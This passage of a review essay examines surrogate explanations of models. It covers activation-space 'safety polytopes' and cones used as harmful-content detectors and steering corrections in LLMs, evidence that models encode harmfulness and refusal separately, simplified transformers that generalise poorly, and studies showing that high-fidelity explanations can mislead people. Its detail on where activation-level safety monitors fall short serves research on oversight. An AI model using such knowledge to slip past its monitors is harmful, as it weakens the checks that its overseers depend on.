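Calling this result "best" may be too strong, because the number of facets was chosen using a score for how well separated the clusters are, not by comparing accuracies. That score is undefined for a single cluster, so two is the lowest number that could be chosen. The autoencoder may not be responsible for the high accuracy. In a comparison of layers, Uehara and colleagues also trained two facets from random starting positions, and these averaged 97.2% at the same layer, compared with 97.0% for the polytopes built with the autoencoder.

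On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the method chose two facets for ten categories and three to five for the rest. In nine categories, accuracy was lower than the best result from random starts, which used between 5 and 25 facets. It fell the most for the child abuse category, from 93.1% with five facets to 83.3% with two. Average accuracy over all categories fell from 88.4% to 86.8%.

Accuracy on BeaverTails is also a poor measure of how useful a polytope is as a filter. On 482 other prompts, adding the polytope to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

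### Replacing a facet with a cone

A flat facet marks everything beyond it as unsafe, however far to the side. Uehara and colleagues suspected that unsafe examples might instead cluster around particular directions, so they also tried cones. A cone has a tip a, an axis of unit length u and an opening angle α. It marks a point z as unsafe if the line from the tip to z makes an angle of less than α with the axis, or

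$$(z-a)\cdot u > \lVert z-a\rVert\cos\alpha .$$

At α = 90° the right-hand side is zero, and the cone becomes a half-space. If the cone is narrower, the safe region is no longer convex. For example, take a cone in the plane with its tip at (1, 0), its axis pointing right and an angle of 45°. The points (2, 3) and (2, −3) are both safe, but (2, 0), halfway between them, is unsafe.

When all parts of the cone were trained at once and the axis pointed the wrong way, training widened the angle until the cone was flat, and then did little to correct the axis. Uehara and colleagues therefore train the axis first, then the angle, then both together. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest accuracy in any category was 53.5% with a two-phase schedule and at least 93% with all three phases.

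The cone's advantage over the polytope is small. In the 12 categories with results for both on the main version of Qwen3.5-9B, the cone was more accurate in five, less accurate in five and equal in two. Its largest gain was 1.7 points, in the child abuse category. Uehara and colleagues also report that the autoencoder did better in 12 of 13 categories, but that result compares two ways of choosing the cone's starting position, not the cone with the polytope.

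The cones had a clearer lead, 95.6% to 94.0%, when a single model with 36 cones or 36 flat facets covered all categories. However, Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's lower score to facets whose weights were on very different scales, a problem the cone's formula avoids. Nine of the 36 cones also opened to 90°, which made them flat facets.

### The labelled region and the model's own region

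All these accuracies measure how well a shape matches labels, so they show what a classifier can read from the activations, not what the model does with them. A polytope could probably also separate French text from English, but that wouldn't show that the model uses the polytope's boundary to decide anything. In BeaverTails, the labels are especially far removed from what the model does, because they are human judgements about texts the model didn't write.

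The model's own decision region would be the set of activations from which it goes on to refuse, or to write something harmful. HarmBench labels come closer to capturing this region because they describe the model's own replies. But activations partway through a harmful reply also reflect the harmful words already written, so a polytope might detect those words instead of whatever led the model to write them.

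Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two regions can differ. They examined activations at the end of a user's request and again after the fixed tokens that the chat format adds. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model refused it at the second.

Zhao and colleagues then shifted the model's activations while asking it whether harmless requests could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they shifted the activations in the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but it still tended to answer no when they used the direction associated with refusal. A polytope could therefore fit the label "harmful" almost perfectly and still be wrong about which requests the model refuses.

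The correction experiments also intervene on activations, and they provide some evidence that the polytope's facets point in directions that affect the output. On requests of a new kind, moving activations inwards more than halved the share of harmful replies for three of four models. Tran and colleagues also tested whether any edit to flagged activations would be enough. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of harmful replies was 18.2% and 12.5% when BarrierSteer's detector triggered two standard fixed edits, and zero with BarrierSteer's own correction. So the direction or size of the edit matters, at least for curved boundaries.

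The drop in harmful replies is weaker evidence about where the boundary lies, because it would also occur if the polytope's border were far from the point at which the model's behaviour changes, as long as the correction pushed activations far enough in a useful direction. The incoherent replies from Ministral-8B show that an edit can suppress harmful text by damaging the text in general. On Llama2-7B, the correction did not help with new kinds of request.

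A more direct test would move activations across one facet in small steps and record where the output changes, with random edits of the same size for comparison. It would also push activations from harmless replies outwards to see whether the model starts writing the kind of text the facet tracks. Similar tests apply to other surrogates (see "When an inaccurate simplification still explains").

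## When an inaccurate simplification still explains

The Safety Polytope prevented far fewer harmful replies for kinds of requests absent from its training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar drop in fidelity in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They simplified the internal calculations of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and compared each simplified network with its original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

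### High agreement on easy data

The first networks learned to complete strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. After training on 200,000 strings, the networks were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing occurred in the training data. They were nearly perfect on new patterns, and correct about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

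The second of their two layers finds the matching bracket. It compares a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a similar list for each earlier position, called a key. The better the match, the more weight that earlier position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- *Dimension reduction* keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most, as measured on 1,000 training strings.
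- *Clustering* replaces each key and each query with the nearest of a limited set of typical ones.
- *One-hot attention* gives all the weight to the best-matching position. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on a sample of data.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns the two often differed, although the original was still almost always right. Clustering had the same problem. One-hot attention matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Using the first two simplifications to predict how well the network handles new strings would therefore underestimate its accuracy, while using the third would overestimate it on deeper nesting.

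The main directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer differences. A hypothetical surrogate shows why that can be enough on some data. It closes the most recent opening bracket whose depth has the same parity (odd or even) as the current depth. After `({}`, the current depth is 1 and the only opening bracket at an odd depth is the round one, so the surrogate correctly closes it. With at most two levels of nesting, it never makes a mistake. After `(({})`, however, the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is the curly one at depth 3, so the surrogate predicts a curly bracket instead of a round one. The simplified networks made this type of error, giving the most weight to a bracket whose depth differed from the correct one by an even number.

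The familiar strings were also short, with at most 30 symbols, whereas the training strings were typically much longer. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data, the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with new patterns. The figure of nearly 100% therefore overstated fidelity even for inputs like the training data.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head (a unit that matches queries with keys) at a time, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same among characters that the original network got right. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no lower on Java with deeper nesting.

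Agreement fell most for names that had already appeared in the same function. Reducing one head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to copy earlier text, which requires finding one exact position. The gap between languages was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close part of the gap. It wouldn't help with a feature that accounts for little of the variation but determines the answer in unusual cases, because dimension reduction discards such features first. Friedman and colleagues compare this to early research on the retina, which used bars and grids as stimuli. Those stimuli could not reveal the function of retinal cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. The networks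 in these experiments were small, and the percentages are weak evidence of how much a large language model would lose.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers such errors a reason to give up surrogates when the stakes are high. Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%. Someone who can't tell which inputs it gets wrong can't rely on it for any of them, and so has no basis for trusting the model either.

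Even a surrogate that gives the same answers as the model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

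Rudin's solution is to use a model that people can read directly. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by being able to read the results, because this helped them find faults in the data.

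Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong applies to a short surrogate that is supposed to cover every input, but it is too strong as a general claim. OpenBox reproduces a network exactly within one linear piece, and an inner approximation contains only points from the decision region. Some decision trees match an entire forest on every input. These explanations can be exact because they cover only some of the inputs or because they may be very long.

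Replacing the model isn't always possible either. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, models that people can read can't solve many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best average outcome, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* adds that nobody has rigorously defined an "interpretable model". Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

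### The comparison with idealised science

Many scientific models explain something despite being false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this to answer Rudin's objection to surrogate models. He restates the objection as three premises: surrogates compute a different function from the original model, they sometimes give different answers, and anything with both defects probably provides little understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both defects and still helps people understand gases.

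The ideal gas law states that PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure within 0.5% of the one given by the more accurate van der Waals equation. In a half-litre container, the pressure it gives is about 25% too high. An engineer can look at the size of the container and decide whether to use the law.

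Fleisher describes three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation: it makes the model simple enough to grasp, marks some factors as unimportant, and draws attention to the pattern the user cares about. LIME, for example, sets the weights of minor features to zero and uses only inputs close to the one it explains.

A bad surrogate can show the same signs. A weight of zero is informative only if the feature makes no difference, and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gave a weight of zero to every feature of a wine. Fleisher acknowledges that the signs are fallible, that a surrogate must also predict well, that LIME and SHAP often disagree, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes only that no objection in principle rules surrogates out. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise argues that fidelity alone can't distinguish a successful idealisation from a deceptive explanation.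 The difference also depends on how people handle a model's limitations and where they use it.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) also defends simple surrogates but denies that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists use *Galilean* idealisations to make a calculation manageable and hope to remove them later. Removing every simplification from a surrogate would give back the original model, which nobody could read. *Aristotelian* idealisations omit irrelevant factors and keep the true causes. But many surrogates that use different features can fit the same model equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which features are the causes.

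Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. On this view, a person understands a model if they can correctly work out what it would do in other circumstances. The surrogate has to approximate the model reasonably well, and developers have to test it on users.

This standard is more demanding than it looks. In one of Páez's examples, a small tree imitates a model of diabetes risk, and a patient can read from it that lower cholesterol and less smoking would change the classification. But a patient who changes only one of these may then have a combination of values that is rare in the data, where the tree's fidelity is unknown. Páez also notes that the tree doesn't give causal information about the world, so a better classification need not mean a lower risk.

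Having many equally good surrogates is also less of a problem for a trained model than for a natural phenomenon. If two surrogates agree on all the recorded data but use different features, a developer can change one of those features and see whether the model's output changes.

### Known limits and the question asked

The comparison with the gas law suggests that an inaccurate surrogate explains a model only if the user knows where it fails and the details it omits don't matter for the question. We can test both conditions on the L-shaped region. Suppose a bank approves an applicant only if x and y both exceed ½, and explains this with the half-plane from the first example, "refuse if x + y ≤ 4/3". The explanation disagrees with the model on 8.3% of applicants, close to the 10% in Rudin's argument.

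All of those errors occur where x + y is between 1 and 3/2. Below 1, the two features can't both exceed ½, so the model always refuses. Above 3/2, both must exceed ½, so it always approves. The explanation is therefore right for all of the 62.5% of applicants outside this band, and wrong for 22% of those inside it. If the bank adds the warning "unreliable when x + y is between 1 and 3/2", the surrogate and its fidelity don't change, but applicants know whether the explanation applies to them. Rudin's objection then holds only for applicants inside the band.

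The second condition depends on what someone wants to know. The half-plane correctly implies that higher values of x and y favour approval, which may be enough for a general description of the model. But it can't be used to advise an applicant with x = 0.4 and y = 0.8, who needs to know the detail it omits, that each feature has its own minimum. According to the half-plane, raising y to 0.95 would lead to approval, but the model refuses everyone whose x is 0.4, whatever their y.

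### Whether people notice

Bank customers can't usually draw the region, so they judge an explanation by whether it seems reasonable. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how much this can mislead people. They asked law students which facts a model for bail decisions should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They then built a model that did the opposite, and three sets of rules that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

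| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Used | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with both | Used | Used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither | Not used | Not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted facts | Not used | Used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to dismiss. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

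Higher fidelity would not have solved the problem, as Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with an example in which two features always have the same value. The model predicts "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate predicts "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0. The two always agree on real data, but if x₂ is a forbidden feature, the surrogate doesn't show that the model uses it.

Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also work out how much imperfection the trick can survive. Let ε be the disagreement between the model and its best unrestricted explanation. Let ε_R be the disagreement between the model and the best alternative model without the forbidden features, and ε_A the extra disagreement when an explanation of that alternative has to look acceptable. Then some acceptable-looking explanation disagrees with the original model on at most

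$$\epsilon + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

of the inputs. With values of 1%, 2% and 1%, the total is 6%, so anyone who accepts a fidelity of 94% could be misled. COMPAS illustrates the opposite error, in which a surrogate adds a feature that the model may not use. A fidelity score can miss both.

Letting people explore the model may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students request different explanations, such as separate rules for each race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model, but six people are too few to be conclusive.

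Every explanation in *How do I fool you?* had high fidelity. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) also tested low-fidelity explanations. Its 286 valid participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's answers in view. Some saw highlights on four words that had determined the classifier's answer, others saw highlights on four random words, and the rest saw no highlights. The determining words alone reproduced 97% to 100% of the classifier's answers, compared with 72% to 77% for the random words.

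| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust (1 to 5) | Switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Random highlights reduced people's reported trust in the medium-accuracy classifier. With the most accurate classifier, people reported the same trust whether the highlights were faithful or random, so they either didn't notice the difference or didn't mind it.

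Participants' behaviour differed from their reports. With the most accurate classifier, they followed its mistakes most often when the highlights were faithful and least often when there were none. A faithful explanation may have made a wrong answer more persuasive. This result is weak, because each participant saw at most about one mistake from that classifier, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous. Highlighted words are also a different kind of explanation from a rule or a shape.

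Neither study supports using trust to measure how good an explanation is. A user test of the kind Páez requires should instead ask people to predict the model's answers on new inputs, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with anchors.

### Checks for different uses

Matching the model's accuracy is not enough to make a surrogate suitable for any of the uses below. The first check is to compare the surrogate's answers with the model's on the same inputs. Further checks depend on how someone will use the explanation.

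Fleisher, who defends idealisation, agrees that an applicant who contests a refusal needs the true reason for it. If a bank tells someone that their income was too low, the income must actually have led to the refusal. Average fidelity is of little use here, since the applicant is a single case and may be near the border. In the L-shaped example, agreement is 91.7% overall but 77.8% in the band that contains all the errors and the border between the two answers. The bank should query the model at the applicant's own values and again just beyond the change recommended in the explanation. If the answer doesn't flip there, the advice is wrong. With a certified range (see "Shapes fitted to queries around one input"), the applicant would also know how far the explanation applies.

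Developers debugging a model want to find faults they don't yet know about, often on unusual inputs. They should measure agreement between the surrogate and the model on data that differs from the training data in ways they expect to encounter, such as longer strings or another programming language. A surrogate adds a second possible source of error. Rudin (2019), in *Don’t debug your black box, replace it*, warns that this can leave a developer more confused than the black box alone. Before trying to repair a fault found in the surrogate, developers have to reproduce it in the original model.

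An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden feature can check most directly by changing that feature and keeping everything else the same. In the proof with two identical features, if positive and negative values are equally common, shuffling the values of x₂ among people lowers the surrogate's agreement with the model from 100% to 50%, which exposes the substitution. The shuffled data contain combinations that no real person has, but they can still show whether the model uses x₂. If the auditor instead wants to know whether outcomes differ between groups, real data are the right test, and a summary of predictions may be enough. ProPublica's linear model could describe a pattern in the scores without revealing how COMPAS produced them.

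An average cannot certify a model, because certification requires ruling out exceptions. Vidal and Ferry distinguish fidelity measured on a sample from the requirement that the surrogate and the model agree on every input in the domain. How hard that requirement is to enforce depends heavily on the types of model involved.

A less faithful surrogate can be the better one when its guarantee only has to hold in one direction. If the bank wants to promise approval to everyone above a certain line, the promise fails only for applicants above the line whom the model refuses. With the line at x + y = 4/3, these are 2.8% of all applicants. Moving the line to x + y = 3/2 eliminates them, but total disagreement rises from 8.3% to 12.5%, and the promise covers only half of the applicants whom the model approves.

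### Four criteria applied to three networks

Biloš and colleagues studied networks that label new rows of a table, and their four criteria for a faithful rule combine several of these checks (see "Decision regions and the ways to simplify them").

For two networks, TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the best rule is a weighted vote. Each labelled row counts towards its own label, weighted by the attention it receives from the new row in layer 9. For the third, TabICLv2, the rule averages the final activations of the labelled rows in each class, then assigns the new row to the class with the nearest average. The table gives the results over 49 datasets.

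| Network | Rule | Network's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Datasets that meet all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Weighted vote | 85.4% | 80.4% | 40 |
| TabICLv2 | Nearest class average | 86.4% | 85.4% | 43 |
| Mitra | Weighted vote | 86.0% | 81.5% | Rejected on its average gap |

The average accuracy gap for TabPFNv2 is 5.0 points, which is larger than the gap that ruled out the rule for Mitra. If the gap is at most 3 points on the 40 datasets that passed, it must average at least about 14 points on the other nine. So the rule for TabPFNv2 probably describes the network well on most tables and badly on a few.

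The number of classes gives some evidence about which tables those are, because the correlation between the vote's probabilities and the network's falls from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten. Later calculations in the network, which the rule omits, seem to matter more when there are many classes. A user can count the classes in a table before relying on the rule, just as an engineer can check the size of a gas container.

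Replacing the attention weights in layer 9 of TabPFNv2 with equal ones reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class, so the network needs the weights that the rule uses. This doesn't show that the weights are sufficient, and Biloš and colleagues say that later calculations may still contribute. They present the rules as simple descriptions of what the networks do with their inputs, not as claims about the internal computation.

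The rules also predicted how each network would fail. If TabPFNv2 effectively takes a weighted vote, changing the labels of the rows that get the most attention should lower its accuracy. If TabICLv2 compares distances to class averages, distorting those distances should also lower its accuracy. Biloš and colleagues designed such attacks, and the networks' accuracy fell. This is better evidence that a rule captures something real than agreement on ordinary test rows, and it is directly useful for debugging.

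The criteria would be too lenient for certifying a model or defending a particular decision. With two equally common classes, a Cohen's kappa of 0.8 means agreement on 90% of inputs, so a rule can pass and still be wrong on the other 10%, the error rate Rudin objects to. With ten equally common classes, it can be wrong on 18%. None of the four criteria requires separate tests near the border or on shifted data, and none accounts for the direction of the errors.

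When the output is a number instead of a class, the vote still describes TabPFNv2, but the rule for TabICLv2 fails. Biloš and colleagues found no simple surrogate that reproduces TabICLv2's predictions in that case.
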